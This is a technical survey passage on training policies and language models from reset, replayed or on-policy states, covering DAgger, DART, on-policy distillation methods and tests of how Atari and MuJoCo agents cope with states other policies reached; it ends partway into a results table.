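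In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trace PPO and GRPO, two common training methods for language models, to the same framework and analyze which visited states are worth resetting to. Suppose a policy spends a share p of its time in states where some action has an advantage above a fixed threshold. An oracle that could pick out those states would reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/p² and raise the guaranteed improvement per round by a factor of 1/p. With p = 0.1, training would need a hundredth of the samples, and the guaranteed improvement would be ten times as large. In practice, the oracle is replaced by the model's own guess about where a failed answer first went wrong. Both the oracle and the model select only from states the policy already reaches, so neither can supply states that only a better policy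 would visit.

### Learning the last step first

*Policy search by dynamic programming* (Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, 2003) describes an algorithm closer to the backward methods used in games. For a task of T steps, it needs a separate start distribution for each step. It first resets to typical states for the final step and picks the best rule for the last action. It then resets to typical states for the step before and picks the best rule there while keeping the last rule fixed, and it continues this way back to the first step. The finished policy has one rule per time step, and the algorithm judges each rule by how well the later rules it has already chosen finish the task.

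With total reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the finished policy falls short of any reference policy in the allowed class by at most

T · ε + T · D

Here ε is how far each rule may fall short of the best available one. D measures how much the start distributions differ from the distributions of states the reference policy visits. It is the absolute difference in probability, summed over all states at each time step and then averaged over the steps. With 20 steps, ε = 0.001 and D = 0.01, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.02 from imperfect rules plus 0.2 from mismatched starts.

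Unlike the mismatch coefficient, D also grows when μ includes start states that a good policy would never visit. If μ is spread evenly over thousands of states and a good policy visits only a few, D is close to its maximum of 2 and the bound is useless. The algorithm can still work in such cases. In one small maze, training from evenly spread starts produced a policy that needed 55 steps in total to reach the goal from all the starting squares. Bagnell and colleagues then reran the algorithm from the states that this policy visited, and the total fell to 48. A robot with unlimited memory would need 39. They report that repeating this procedure never makes the policy worse.

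### Two rooms that look the same

The robot in that maze sees only which directions are open, so different squares can look identical to it. The start distribution then determines which of those squares the policy favors.

Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, each with a left and a right button. The left button earns 1 point in room A and nothing in room B, and the right button does the opposite. The real task always begins in room B, but an engineer has collected saved states, and 99% of the training starts are in room A. The policy receives the same picture in both rooms and has no memory, so it must press left with the same probability q in each. Its average training reward is

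0.99 · q + 0.01 · (1 − q)

which is highest when q = 1. Training therefore produces a policy that always presses left, scores 0.99 in training and scores 0 in the real task. The opposite policy would score 1 in the real task but only 0.01 in training.

Kakade and Langford's bound still holds here. The task lasts one step, so the factors of 1/(1 − γ) drop out. The mismatch coefficient is 1/0.01 = 100. In room B, the other button has an advantage of 1, so ε is 0.01. Multiplying the coefficient by ε gives 1, which equals the loss. In most learning problems, more data or longer training would reduce ε. They can't here, because the policy cannot press different buttons in rooms it cannot tell apart, and it is already the best policy of its kind under μ. Kakade and Langford warned of this possibility when they introduced their method.

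The policy would learn the right button for room B if it could tell the rooms apart, because it could then learn both buttons. It would also learn the right button if more than half of the training starts were in room B, though it would then press the wrong one in the other room, which it never enters. The look-alike rooms in Pitfall cause the same problem when a reset removes the history that would distinguish them.

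Training from μ can produce a poor policy even when the policy class contains the optimal policy for every state. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) gives a two-step task in which μ includes a state that no policy can reach from the true start. At the second step, the two candidate rules score almost equally under μ, so Bagnell and colleagues' algorithm has a substantial chance of picking the wrong one. With that rule fixed, the wrong choice at the first step scores 3/4 and the right one 1/4, so the algorithm picks the wrong one again. The finished policy loses slightly more than 1 point from the true start.

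### What resets make learnable

These results take a start distribution as given. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, study what a learner can do if it can reset only to states it has already visited, as Go-Explore does. They evaluate the finished policy from the true start, without resets.

Their main theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Coverability:** some distribution exists under which no policy visits any combination of state and action more than C times as often as the distribution does. The learner doesn't need to know this distribution.
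- **Realizability:** the learner has a set of candidate value functions, and one of them correctly gives the future reward of every action under optimal play.

Under these assumptions, the SimGolf algorithm comes within ε of optimal. The number of episodes it needs grows as H⁵C²/ε⁴, where H is the number of steps in the task, and with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

SimGolf uses resets to check candidate value functions. In a correct value function, an action's value equals its reward plus the average value of the states that can follow. In a random environment, one attempt shows only one of those states, so a correct candidate can appear wrong by chance. SimGolf therefore returns to the same state, repeats the same action many times and averages the results. It discards candidates that fit poorly and acts on the most optimistic one left. Earlier methods that could not reset needed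 much stronger assumptions about the candidates.

From this, Mhammedi and colleagues proved for the first time that a learner can handle a general class of problems with distracting backgrounds. In these problems, a few underlying states determine the reward, but what the learner sees also depends on changes that its actions don't affect, such as traffic passing behind a robot.

SimGolf takes too much computation to be practical. A second algorithm, RVFS, is more efficient. Whenever its policy changes, RVFS runs the new policy and tests whether the value estimates still hold in the states it reaches. If a test fails, RVFS adds that state to its collection of reset points and fits the estimates again. At the end, it trains an ordinary policy to imitate the result, so that no resets are needed in use. RVFS needs stronger assumptions, and its bound grows as H²³, where H is the length of the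 task, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by more than eight million.

Mhammedi and colleagues only conjecture that their main result is impossible without resets.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many practical methods search for a good policy directly, without a set of value functions guaranteed to contain the right one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that resets help much less in that case. For some tasks with a coverability of only 2, a learner that can query any action in any state still needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with H.

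A well-spread μ doesn't solve this either. The proof in effect uses a longer version of the two rooms. μ contains both the real states and decoy states, which no policy can reach from the true start and where the final reward is reversed. From a random training start, every fixed sequence of actions succeeds exactly half the time, so the learner can't tell from the rewards which sequence works in the real task. It also can't identify the decoys by memory, because it almost never sees the same observation twice.

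That proof relies on a policy class that leaves out the optimal policy. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) shows that even when the class includes the optimal policy, the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with H. This can happen even if no policy visits any state more than four times as often as μ does. Li used results obtained with the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro.

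If no single action leads to any next state with more than C times the probability μ gives that state, which is a stricter kind of coverage, the exponent grows with √H instead of H. For a task of 100 steps, ignoring constants, this reduces 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) to 2¹⁰ (1,024). Li's algorithm achieves this by learning blocks of about √H steps at a time. It can multiply an error by C only between blocks, while Bagnell and colleagues' algorithm can do so at every step as it moves backward. However, Li's algorithm has to try random action sequences within each block.

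The table shows how the worst case grows with the number of steps. A set of policies is *complete* if, for every policy in the set, it also contains the policy that picks the best next action assuming the original policy takes over afterward. Every row assumes some form of good coverage.

| Where the learner can reset | What it has to choose from | Episodes or samples needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
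| Visited states | Value functions, including the optimal one | Polynomial in H | Mhammedi and colleagues |
| Any state | A complete set of policies | Exponential in H | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
| States drawn from μ | A complete set of policies | Polynomial in H | Bagnell and colleagues' algorithm |
| States drawn from μ | Any set of policies | Exponential in H | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
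| States drawn from μ | Policies, including the optimal one | Exponential in H, or in √H with the stricter coverage | Li |
| States drawn from μ and visited states | Any set of policies, in tasks with few underlying states and the stricter coverage | Polynomial in H | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |

*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) proves that returning to earlier prefixes can exponentially reduce the number of samples a learner needs from a language model. In the proof's example, one hidden sequence of tokens is correct. The model slightly prefers the right token while the text so far is correct, and picks at random after any mistake. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a 50% chance of the right one at each step, and a sequence of 21 tokens, a learner that always samples from the beginning needs about 350,000 samples to reliably distinguish two models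 that differ only in the final token. Seeing the model's full probabilities along each sampled answer doesn't reduce that number. A learner that can return to a prefix and extend it one token at a time recovers the whole sequence with 90% probability from 4,074 single-token samples, without text from another source.

### What the theorems leave to the neural network

The theorems cover some states that never came up in training. In Bagnell and colleagues' analysis, a policy that does well on enough states drawn from μ will also do well on new states drawn from μ. The number of samples needed depends on the complexity of the policy class, not on the number of states.

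The guarantees don't cover states that the start-state distribution μ cannot produce, and for language models that includes almost every state. Suppose the training starts are 1,000 saved half-solutions. From the bare question, a model will nearly always write something else, even if it makes the same argument. If an optimal policy also writes something else, the mismatch coefficient is infinite. Treating all texts that make the same argument as a single state might make the coefficient finite. But the bound would then rest on the assumption that the model continues all of them equally well, which is what one would have to show to establish forward transfer.

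Similarly, the bound does not cover backward transfer, because the theorems provide no guarantee for an opening that no training trajectory includes. Setlur and colleagues avoid this gap in their guarantee for partial solutions by keeping the original problems in the training set. Their guarantee also requires the partial solutions to come from correct answers that a policy in the class could produce.

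The theorems also assume that the learner can find a nearly best policy or value function within its class, which training a neural network does not ensure. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), errors in approximate value functions can corrupt the policy updates and make learning unstable, even with unlimited data. The paper proposes a variant of conservative policy iteration designed to guarantee improvement at every step despite these errors. Mhammedi and colleagues note that it is hard to say which reset points would suffice for a neural network, because these networks don't reliably extrapolate from one state to another.

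*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the formal rule for choosing reset points with an estimate of the network's uncertainty. Some attempts begin at the true start, and the rest begin at the most uncertain state in a sample of those already visited. In Deep Sea, a test that requires a long series of correct moves, several learners solved the task with these resets and got no reward without them. With the same approach, a fairly simple learner scored above human level in Montezuma's Revenge. These results show that resets can help neural networks in practice, but the proofs behind the method apply to simpler, linear models.

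## What changes when the supervised states are the learner's own?

If an expert can show the right action, the learner can copy the expert and doesn't need a reward. The simplest way is *behavior cloning*, which is supervised fine-tuning on recordings of the expert. But the recordings cover the states the expert visits, while the learner has to act in the states it reaches itself. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes an early self-driving car, trained on human driving, that drifted toward the edge of the road and could not recover. Human drivers rarely get that close to the edge, so their recordings contain few examples of steering back. The alternative is to let the learner act and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches.

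### How one mistake leads to many

Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the expert's states, and the task has T steps. The chance that the policy leaves the expert's path at some point is then at most Tε. After that, it may be in states it never saw in training and choose wrongly at every remaining step, which adds at most T mistakes. The expected number of extra mistakes is therefore at most

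T · Tε = εT²

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives this bound and notes that some problems show quadratic growth. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 mistakes, so the policy could be wrong at every step.

If a policy slips with probability 0.01 at each step and cannot recover, so that every step after a slip also counts as a mistake, it makes about 37 mistakes in 100 steps on average. For T steps and a small enough slip probability ε, the average is about εT²/2. In a milder example that Ross and colleagues cite, a second mistake can cancel the first, and the average is about 29. If the policy kept the 99% accuracy it has in the expert's states, it would average one mistake.

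Now measure ε in the states that the learner reaches itself. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterward. Imagine that the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert finishes. Letting the learner act for one more step raises the cost only if the two disagree in the state at that step, and then by at most u. Going from the expert acting throughout to the learner acting throughout takes T such changes, so the total extra cost is at most

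u · Tε

This is the performance difference lemma again, with the expert as the old policy. If we measure performance by the number of mistakes, u is at most 1 and the bound is one mistake in 100 steps. If recovering from a mistake takes five steps, the bound is 5. On the road with no way back, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 100 again. Training in the learner's own states therefore helps most when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

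### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the policy in the states it reaches:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy from the true start and save the states it visits. The expert may take over a random share of the actions, and this share shrinks from round to round.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in every saved state.
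4. Add these states and actions to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

DAgger doesn't need resets, because the policy reaches each training state itself. These states are natural when the policy visits them and replayed when later policies train on them.

The expert has to choose actions for states it would never have entered. This is easy for a planning program but harder for a person, who must, for example, give the right steering angle while the learner is driving. Laskey and colleagues point out that such corrections can be tedious and that a physical robot may visit dangerous states while they are being collected.

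DAgger guarantees that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of its policies exceeds the expert's cost by at most about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. It may be larger than the error on the expert's states, since one policy now has to fit both ordinary driving and recoveries. If the policy class is too simple to fit both, the linear bound can still be large.

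The original DAgger experiments included a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A human supplied the steering, and the learner was a linear controller. More laps of expert driving did not help the cloned controller, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. DAgger collected one lap per round, and after 15 rounds its controller no longer fell off.

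In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when pressed against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert labeled those states with the right action, and later policies learned to get free. They covered about 3,000 units of stages about 4,250 units long.

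The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses each prediction to help identify the next letter. Accuracy was 83.6% after training with correct previous letters and 85.5% with DAgger. An earlier mistake changes only a small part of the input, since the image of the next letter stays the same.

### Putting the errors into the demonstrations

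Laskey and colleagues' method, DART, adds random noise to the expert's controls during demonstrations instead of running the learner. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the expert has to bring it back. The learner trains on the actions the expert intended, so it gets examples of recovery without learning to imitate the noise.

The noise should resemble the learner's errors. DART collects some demonstrations, trains a provisional policy, and compares its actions with the expert's in the recorded states. If the policy is often wrong about steering but almost never about speed, DART adds most of the noise to steering. It then scales the noise to match a guess at the final policy's total error, collects more demonstrations, and repeats.

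For errors on a scale from 0 to 1, the learner's total error on its own trajectories differs from its error on the noisy demonstrations by at most

T · √(D/2)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of trajectories. It becomes infinite if the learner does something that never happens in the demonstrations, much like the mismatch coefficient. Without noise, one action that a deterministic expert would never take is enough. Noise makes D finite by giving such actions some probability.

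In simulated walking tasks, DART matched DAgger's performance, and on a humanoid body it was up to three times as fast because it doesn't have to keep retraining and running new policies. The noise lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. When four people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART did 62% better than behavior cloning on average.

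At least in its basic form, DART draws its noise from the same distribution in every state, so the noise may not reproduce the errors of a learner that fails only at one sharp bend. Laskey and colleagues also assume that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which may be false for human experts. If the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data, the noise offers no improvement.

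### When the expert's states are enough

The quadratic bound is correct, but it combines two worst cases that may not occur together. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps can mean that nearly every trajectory contains one mistake, or that one trajectory in 100 is wrong throughout and the other 99 are perfect. In the second case, the policy averages one mistake per trajectory, not the 100 that the bound allows.

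Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a trajectory. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, this probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's then adds no factor of the trajectory length T.

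They analyze training with the *log loss*, which penalizes a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability and is also the standard loss for language models. If n is the number of demonstrations, R the largest possible total reward, and |Π| the number of candidate policies, the loss compared with the expert is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

For a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14 for a task of any length. If every step can earn a reward, R grows with T, so the bound grows too, but only linearly.

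The result requires that the candidate policies include the expert. Their number must also not grow with the task length T, since the result could then depend on T indirectly. A fixed number of candidates is natural when the same network parameters are used at every step. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better for every set of candidate policies. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the loss. The loss did grow with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because the expert's rule became harder to represent.

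Asking the expert about the learner's states can still help. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's opening move is random and very complicated, but the right response to any opening is simple. Behavior cloning has to learn the opening, whereas DAgger can let the learner open badly and teach it to correct the mistake at the second step.

Several other results limit the case for behavior cloning:

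- **Continuous actions.** A robot's motor command is never exactly the expert's, so counting exact disagreements no longer helps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even with arbitrarily long demonstrations. As *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains, a good fit on the expert's trajectories guarantees a match only near those trajectories.
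- **A model that can't represent the expert.** Errors can also grow with length in next-token prediction. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), access to the expert during training reduces this to some extent in practice.
- **An expert that makes mistakes.** Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert that acts according to a noise distribution with probability η at each step. To match the expert without the noise, a learner that sees only recordings may need a number of them that grows as (1 − η)⁻ᵀ. With η = 0.1 and T = 100, only about one recording in 38,000 has no noisy step. A learner that can query the noisy expert in its own states needs a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with T.

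The noise in DART is different because it affects only where the expert ends up. The recorded action is still the right one.

Most of these conditions are hard to check in practice. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, low imitation error still does not guarantee that a robot will succeed when it acts on its own.

### A teacher that grades the student's text

For language models, the expert is usually another model, the *teacher*. In ordinary distillation, a *student* model learns to reproduce text that the teacher wrote. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher grades it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, describe a common version in which the signal for each token is

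log π_teacher(token | text so far) − log π_student(token | text so far)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, training makes the token more likely. The average signal over the student's own choices is the negative of the *reverse KL divergence*, so training brings the student's distribution closer to the teacher's in the states the student visits.

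A teacher model removes most of the labor in DAgger, since it can assign a probability to every token of any text. On-policy distillation can also raise scores much more than supervised fine-tuning. In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student to solve competition mathematics with a Python tool. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions raised the student's average score from 45.0% to 46.1%, and on-policy distillation from the same teacher raised it to 55.1%.

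But a teacher's probabilities can be a poor guide in states the teacher would rarely reach. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with a different student, plain on-policy distillation reached 25.8% in mathematics, while offline training on the teacher's outputs reached 33.1%. The student often kept writing after its final answer. When a text is already repetitive, the teacher may assign high probability to more repetition, so training on its probabilities doesn't reliably discourage it. With a separate training signal for stopping properly, on-policy distillation reached 38.9%.

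### ReOPD: student turns after teacher prefixes

This problem is harder for agents because every action changes what they observe next. On-policy distillation is also slow for agents, since the student must run real tools throughout training. Liao and colleagues' method, *ReOPD*, uses saved teacher trajectories instead. For a chosen turn, it gives the student a saved prefix, which contains the question and everything the teacher did and observed before that turn. The student writes the turn, and the teacher grades every token. ReOPD then moves on to another prefix without ever executing the student's action.

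After the first turn, the start states are therefore injected, and only the text of the current turn is on-policy. The saved trajectories can come from the teacher's reinforcement learning, so collecting them may take no extra work.

Liao and colleagues compare this training objective with an ideal one, which would use the student's own histories and a perfect target for each turn. The two differ by at most the sum, over all turns, of

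2B · TV + teacher error

TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of training histories and the distribution of histories the student would reach. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. B is the largest possible loss against the perfect target. The teacher error is the average change in loss on the training histories when the real teacher replaces that target.

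The bound follows from two substitutions. Replacing the student's histories with the training histories, while keeping the perfect target, changes the average loss by at most 2B · TV. Replacing the perfect target with the teacher then adds the teacher error.

Fully on-policy training makes TV zero, but the teacher may be unreliable in the states the student reaches. Teacher prefixes reduce the teacher's error but increase TV. For example, suppose B = 1 and the teacher's error is 0.5 in the student's own states. On-policy training then has a bound of 0.5 for that turn. If teacher prefixes reduce the error to 0.1, the bound is 0.3 when TV is 0.1, which is lower than the on-policy bound, but 0.7 when TV is 0.3, which is higher.

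The bound shows why the best states may lie between the two extremes, but a trainer can't use it to find them because nobody knows the perfect target. A student will also rarely reproduce several turns of a teacher's text word for word, so TV is probably close to 1 after a few turns, which makes the bound very loose.

In principle, ReOPD could weight each saved prefix by the ratio of the student's probability of writing it to the teacher's. This ratio usually shrinks with every turn, because the teacher chose the actions, but it also varies widely between prefixes. Liao and colleagues therefore replace it with a *step-decay schedule*, which samples turn t with a probability proportional to κᵗ. With their setting of κ = 0.6, the first turn of a ten-turn trajectory gets 40% of the samples, the first three turns get 79%, and the tenth gets 0.4%.

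ReOPD's schedule mostly avoids training on late prefixes and does not make them more like the student's own. The first turn begins with only the question, so a large part of ReOPD's training takes place in a state the student would encounter on its own.

The table gives average scores in percent. Each student was tested on complete tasks with live tools, where every history was its own.

| Task | Teacher → student (parameters) | Teacher | On-policy distillation | ReOPD |
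|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4B → 4B | 55.5 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| Mathematics | 8B → 4B | 49.9 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| Mathematics | 30B → 4B | 62.7 | 51.1 | 52.5 |
| Mathematics | 30B → 8B | 62.7 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Search | 4B → 4B | 40.4 | 40.6 | 40.5 |
| Search | 8B → 4B | 41.0 | 39.1 | 39.0 |

ReOPD did better than fully on-policy training in mathematics and about equally well in search. It made no tool calls during training, and its rollouts were at least four times as fast. The two methods were also about equal when one student learned both tasks together. The student therefore did not need to train on fully on-policy states to perform well in the states it reached itself.

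The reason for ReOPD's advantage is less certain. Liao and colleagues expect the advantage to be largest when the gap between teacher and student is wide, because the student then reaches states unfamiliar to the teacher. But with the 4B student, ReOPD beat on-policy distillation by 2.7 points using the lowest-scoring teacher and by 1.4 using the highest-scoring one. Test scores are only a rough measure of this gap, since the theory concerns how differently the two models behave at each turn.

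Other experiments support the idea more directly. Students did best when training favored early turns. With an 8B teacher, they also did best when the prefixes came from that teacher. Prefixes from larger or stronger models led to worse results, though those models presumably made fewer mistakes. This fits the view that the teacher grades most reliably in states it would reach itself.

### Guided-OPD: withdrawing the teacher's help

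Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, address the same problem but let the agent act in the real environment throughout training. In their method, *Guided-OPD*, the teacher takes each turn with probability β and the student takes it otherwise, both continuing the same history. β starts at 1 and falls to 0 over the first 80% of training, so the student acts alone for the rest. DAgger similarly has an option for the expert to take a shrinking share of the actions.

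The student learns to avoid tokens that the teacher gives low probability when it trains on its own turns, and to give the teacher's tokens more probability when it trains on the teacher's turns.

Li and colleagues tested students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on household tasks, science tasks and online shopping, all in text form. Compared with on-policy distillation, Guided-OPD raised the average share of completed tasks from 11.3% to 15.0% for the smallest student and from 21.1% to 25.4% for the largest. An experiment with the middle student shows how much the gradual withdrawal contributed:

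| Share of turns taken by the teacher | Average score, with partial credit | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (on-policy distillation) | 32.3 | 16.1 |
| 25% throughout | 34.4 | 16.1 |
| 50% throughout | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| 75% throughout | 35.9 | 14.8 |
| From 100% down to none | 37.9 | 19.9 |

Constant help from the teacher raised the partial-credit score but not the completion rate, probably because the student learned many useful steps but had too little practice completing a whole task without the teacher. Ending training with natural states made a clear difference here, while ReOPD did well without such a phase beyond the first turn. The papers use different tasks, and neither includes the other's method as a baseline.

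Li and colleagues base their diagnosis on the teacher's *perplexity*, which is higher when the teacher assigns lower probability to the student's text. Perplexity rose from turn to turn in ordinary on-policy distillation, and Guided-OPD lowered it. But a good teacher should also assign low probability to a bad action. High perplexity shows that the two models disagree, but it is weaker evidence that the teacher's grades are wrong.

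### Branching from the student's own prefixes

Chen and colleagues' *BranchOPD* uses replayed states. The student first writes a complete answer. The program then chooses up to three points where the student was uncertain or the teacher disagreed with it, and the student writes two new continuations from each. The teacher grades all of them.

BranchOPD scored 44.4% in mathematics, while on-policy distillation with seven separate answers per question scored 39.1%. Both methods produced the same number of complete answers and used the same training signal for stopping properly, so the advantage comes from choosing where to restart or from sharing prefixes. The restart states are recent enough that the current student could plausibly reach them again.

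### Learning to correct mistakes

A model can also practice recovery by correcting wrong answers, and again the source of the errors matters. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues had a Gemini model answer mathematics problems, then check its work and answer again. They fine-tuned the model on pairs of answers in which a wrong first attempt was followed by a correct second one. During this training, the model got better at correcting first attempts by its earlier version but worse at correcting its own new ones. Its new errors differed enough from the earlier ones that the improvement did not transfer to them.

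Their alternative, *SCoRe*, uses reinforcement learning on attempts that the current model writes. It begins by training the second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to the starting model's, so that the model doesn't put its best answer first and leave it unchanged. It then trains both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. The starting model's accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it tried to correct itself. After fine-tuning on the pairs, the second attempt was 1.8 points more accurate than the first. With SCoRe, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second.

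In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on text with errors also teaches a model to make errors. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems and inserted wrong steps into some of the training solutions. Immediately after each wrong step, they placed a marker that retracts it, then the right step. Accuracy on hard problems rose from 78% when the training solutions were error-free to 94% when they contained many errors and corrections.

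The models rarely made errors like the inserted ones when they solved new problems, even though the researchers had not masked the wrong steps. One plausible reason is that the wrong steps were random, so no single wrong step became more likely than the right one. These models also tend to make the same kind of error themselves, such as trying to calculate a quantity before the necessary values are known. The inserted errors are therefore closer to states the models reach themselves than another model's complete wrong answer would be.

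The timing of the training also mattered. Ye and colleagues took a model that had learned only from error-free solutions and fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on the same kind of corrections, but the model did not gain the same ability.

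## Do game and robot policies cope with states that other policies reached?

Game and robot policies often don't cope with states that other policies reached. A policy that almost never fails from its usual start can fail most of the time when it takes over from another good policy partway through a task. Training from more varied states helps, but how much depends on the task and on how closely those states resemble the test states.

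In most of the experiments behind this answer, researchers train a policy on natural states and then test whether it can carry on from injected ones. This reverses the direction of transfer, so it can't show whether training at injected states improves behavior in natural ones. It does measure how much a policy's skill depends on the states it practiced in, and strong dependence is a bad sign for transfer in either direction.

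### Human starts in Atari games

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a test called *human starts*. For each of 49 Atari games, the test uses 100 random moments from a professional player's games. The policy takes over at each one, and only points earned after that count toward its score. The usual test instead began at the opening screen, after a random number of do-nothing actions.

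van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, compare the two tests for DQN, an early neural-network learner for Atari. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional human scores 100, DQN's median over the 49 games was 93.5 in the usual test and 47.5 from human starts. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because the usual test lasted up to 5 minutes and the other up to 30.

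Results vary widely from game to game. The table shows a selection of Nair and colleagues' scores, on the same scale, for DQN and their own system, Gorila. Gorila uses the same learning method but plays 100 copies of the game in parallel.

| Game | DQN, usual start | DQN, human starts | Gorila, usual start | Gorila, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1,327 | 1,149 | 1,331 | 1,184 |
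| Robotank | 509 | 863 | 353 | 914 |
| Pong | 132 | 102 | 130 | 104 |
| Zaxxon | 54 | 4 | 78 | 71 |
| Asterix | 70 | −1 | 75 | 43 |
| Wizard of Wor | 67 | −15 | 314 | 257 |

DQN coped well in Pong and Breakout, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor it did no better than random play from the same moments, so the difficulty of those moments can't explain the result. Gorila's performance dropped much less in those last two games. Nair and colleagues suggest that its 100 parallel players, each following a slightly different policy, showed the network many more states. This is plausible, but Gorila also differed from DQN in other ways, such as how it updated its network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the parallel players.

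Later Atari agents still scored lower from human starts, but they lost less than DQN, whose median score had fallen by about half. According to *Observe and Look Further* (2018), Rainbow's median fell by a third, from 231 to 153, and Ape-X's by less than a fifth, from 434 to 358.

### Changing one thing at a time in Amidar

A state from a human's game differs from a policy's own states in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused a failure. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so that they could change single features of it. The player in Amidar moves along the lines of a grid, scores the first time it covers each line segment, and dies if it touches any of five enemies.

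They call a state *on-policy* if the policy reaches it from the true start with more than negligible probability. A state is *off-policy* if this policy doesn't reach it but some other policy would. It is *unreachable* if it is valid under the rules but no policy could reach it in the original game.

The off-policy states came from games played by four people, games played by differently trained networks, and the policy's own games after it was forced to take 10 or 20 random actions partway through. The unreachable states came from changing the board before play began, by removing enemies, moving one enemy along its track, adding a segment, marking up to four segments as already covered, or putting the player somewhere else.

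The network handled some of these changes very badly. In one example, starting with a single segment already covered cut the reward by a factor of about ten, even though the player had less to do. With covered segments or a new starting position, the player mostly stood still and often died before covering anything. Neither change makes the game much harder. Networks that trained on boards with covered segments earned 77% of the original network's normal reward, and networks that trained with random starting positions earned 90%.

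The original network's estimates of future reward were about right on average in states it reached itself. In off-policy and unreachable states, where it also acted poorly, the estimates were too high. The reward was lowest where the estimates were furthest off.

More varied starts helped most among the training changes that Witty and colleagues tried. A network that began every training game with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward as the original network from human starts and on the altered boards, and it did better in every test. Longer training made performance on the altered boards slightly worse, even though reward in the normal game kept rising.

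### Taking over from a stranger

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, ran the largest of these tests on simulated robots. They used four tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, each requiring a body to move forward without falling. The Humanoid has two legs and an upper body to balance, Walker2d has two legs, Hopper has one and Ant has four. For each task, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, for a total of 160.

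In their *relay evaluation*, one agent starts the run and another takes over:

1. The first agent completes 200 runs, and the researchers keep the 100 with the highest reward.
2. They pick five states from each of those runs.
3. The second agent, a stranger to the first, starts from each state and has to continue for a fixed number of steps.
4. If the body falls and the simulator ends the run, the second agent has failed.

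A competent policy can recover from each of these states, because the first agent went on from it to finish a good run. The table gives failure rates in percent. The first number in each cell is the rate when agents continued from states in their own runs, and the second is the rate when they took over from other agents trained with the same algorithm, which differed only in the random choices made during training.

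| Task | SAC | TD3 | PPO | PPO trained to tolerate errors in its observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
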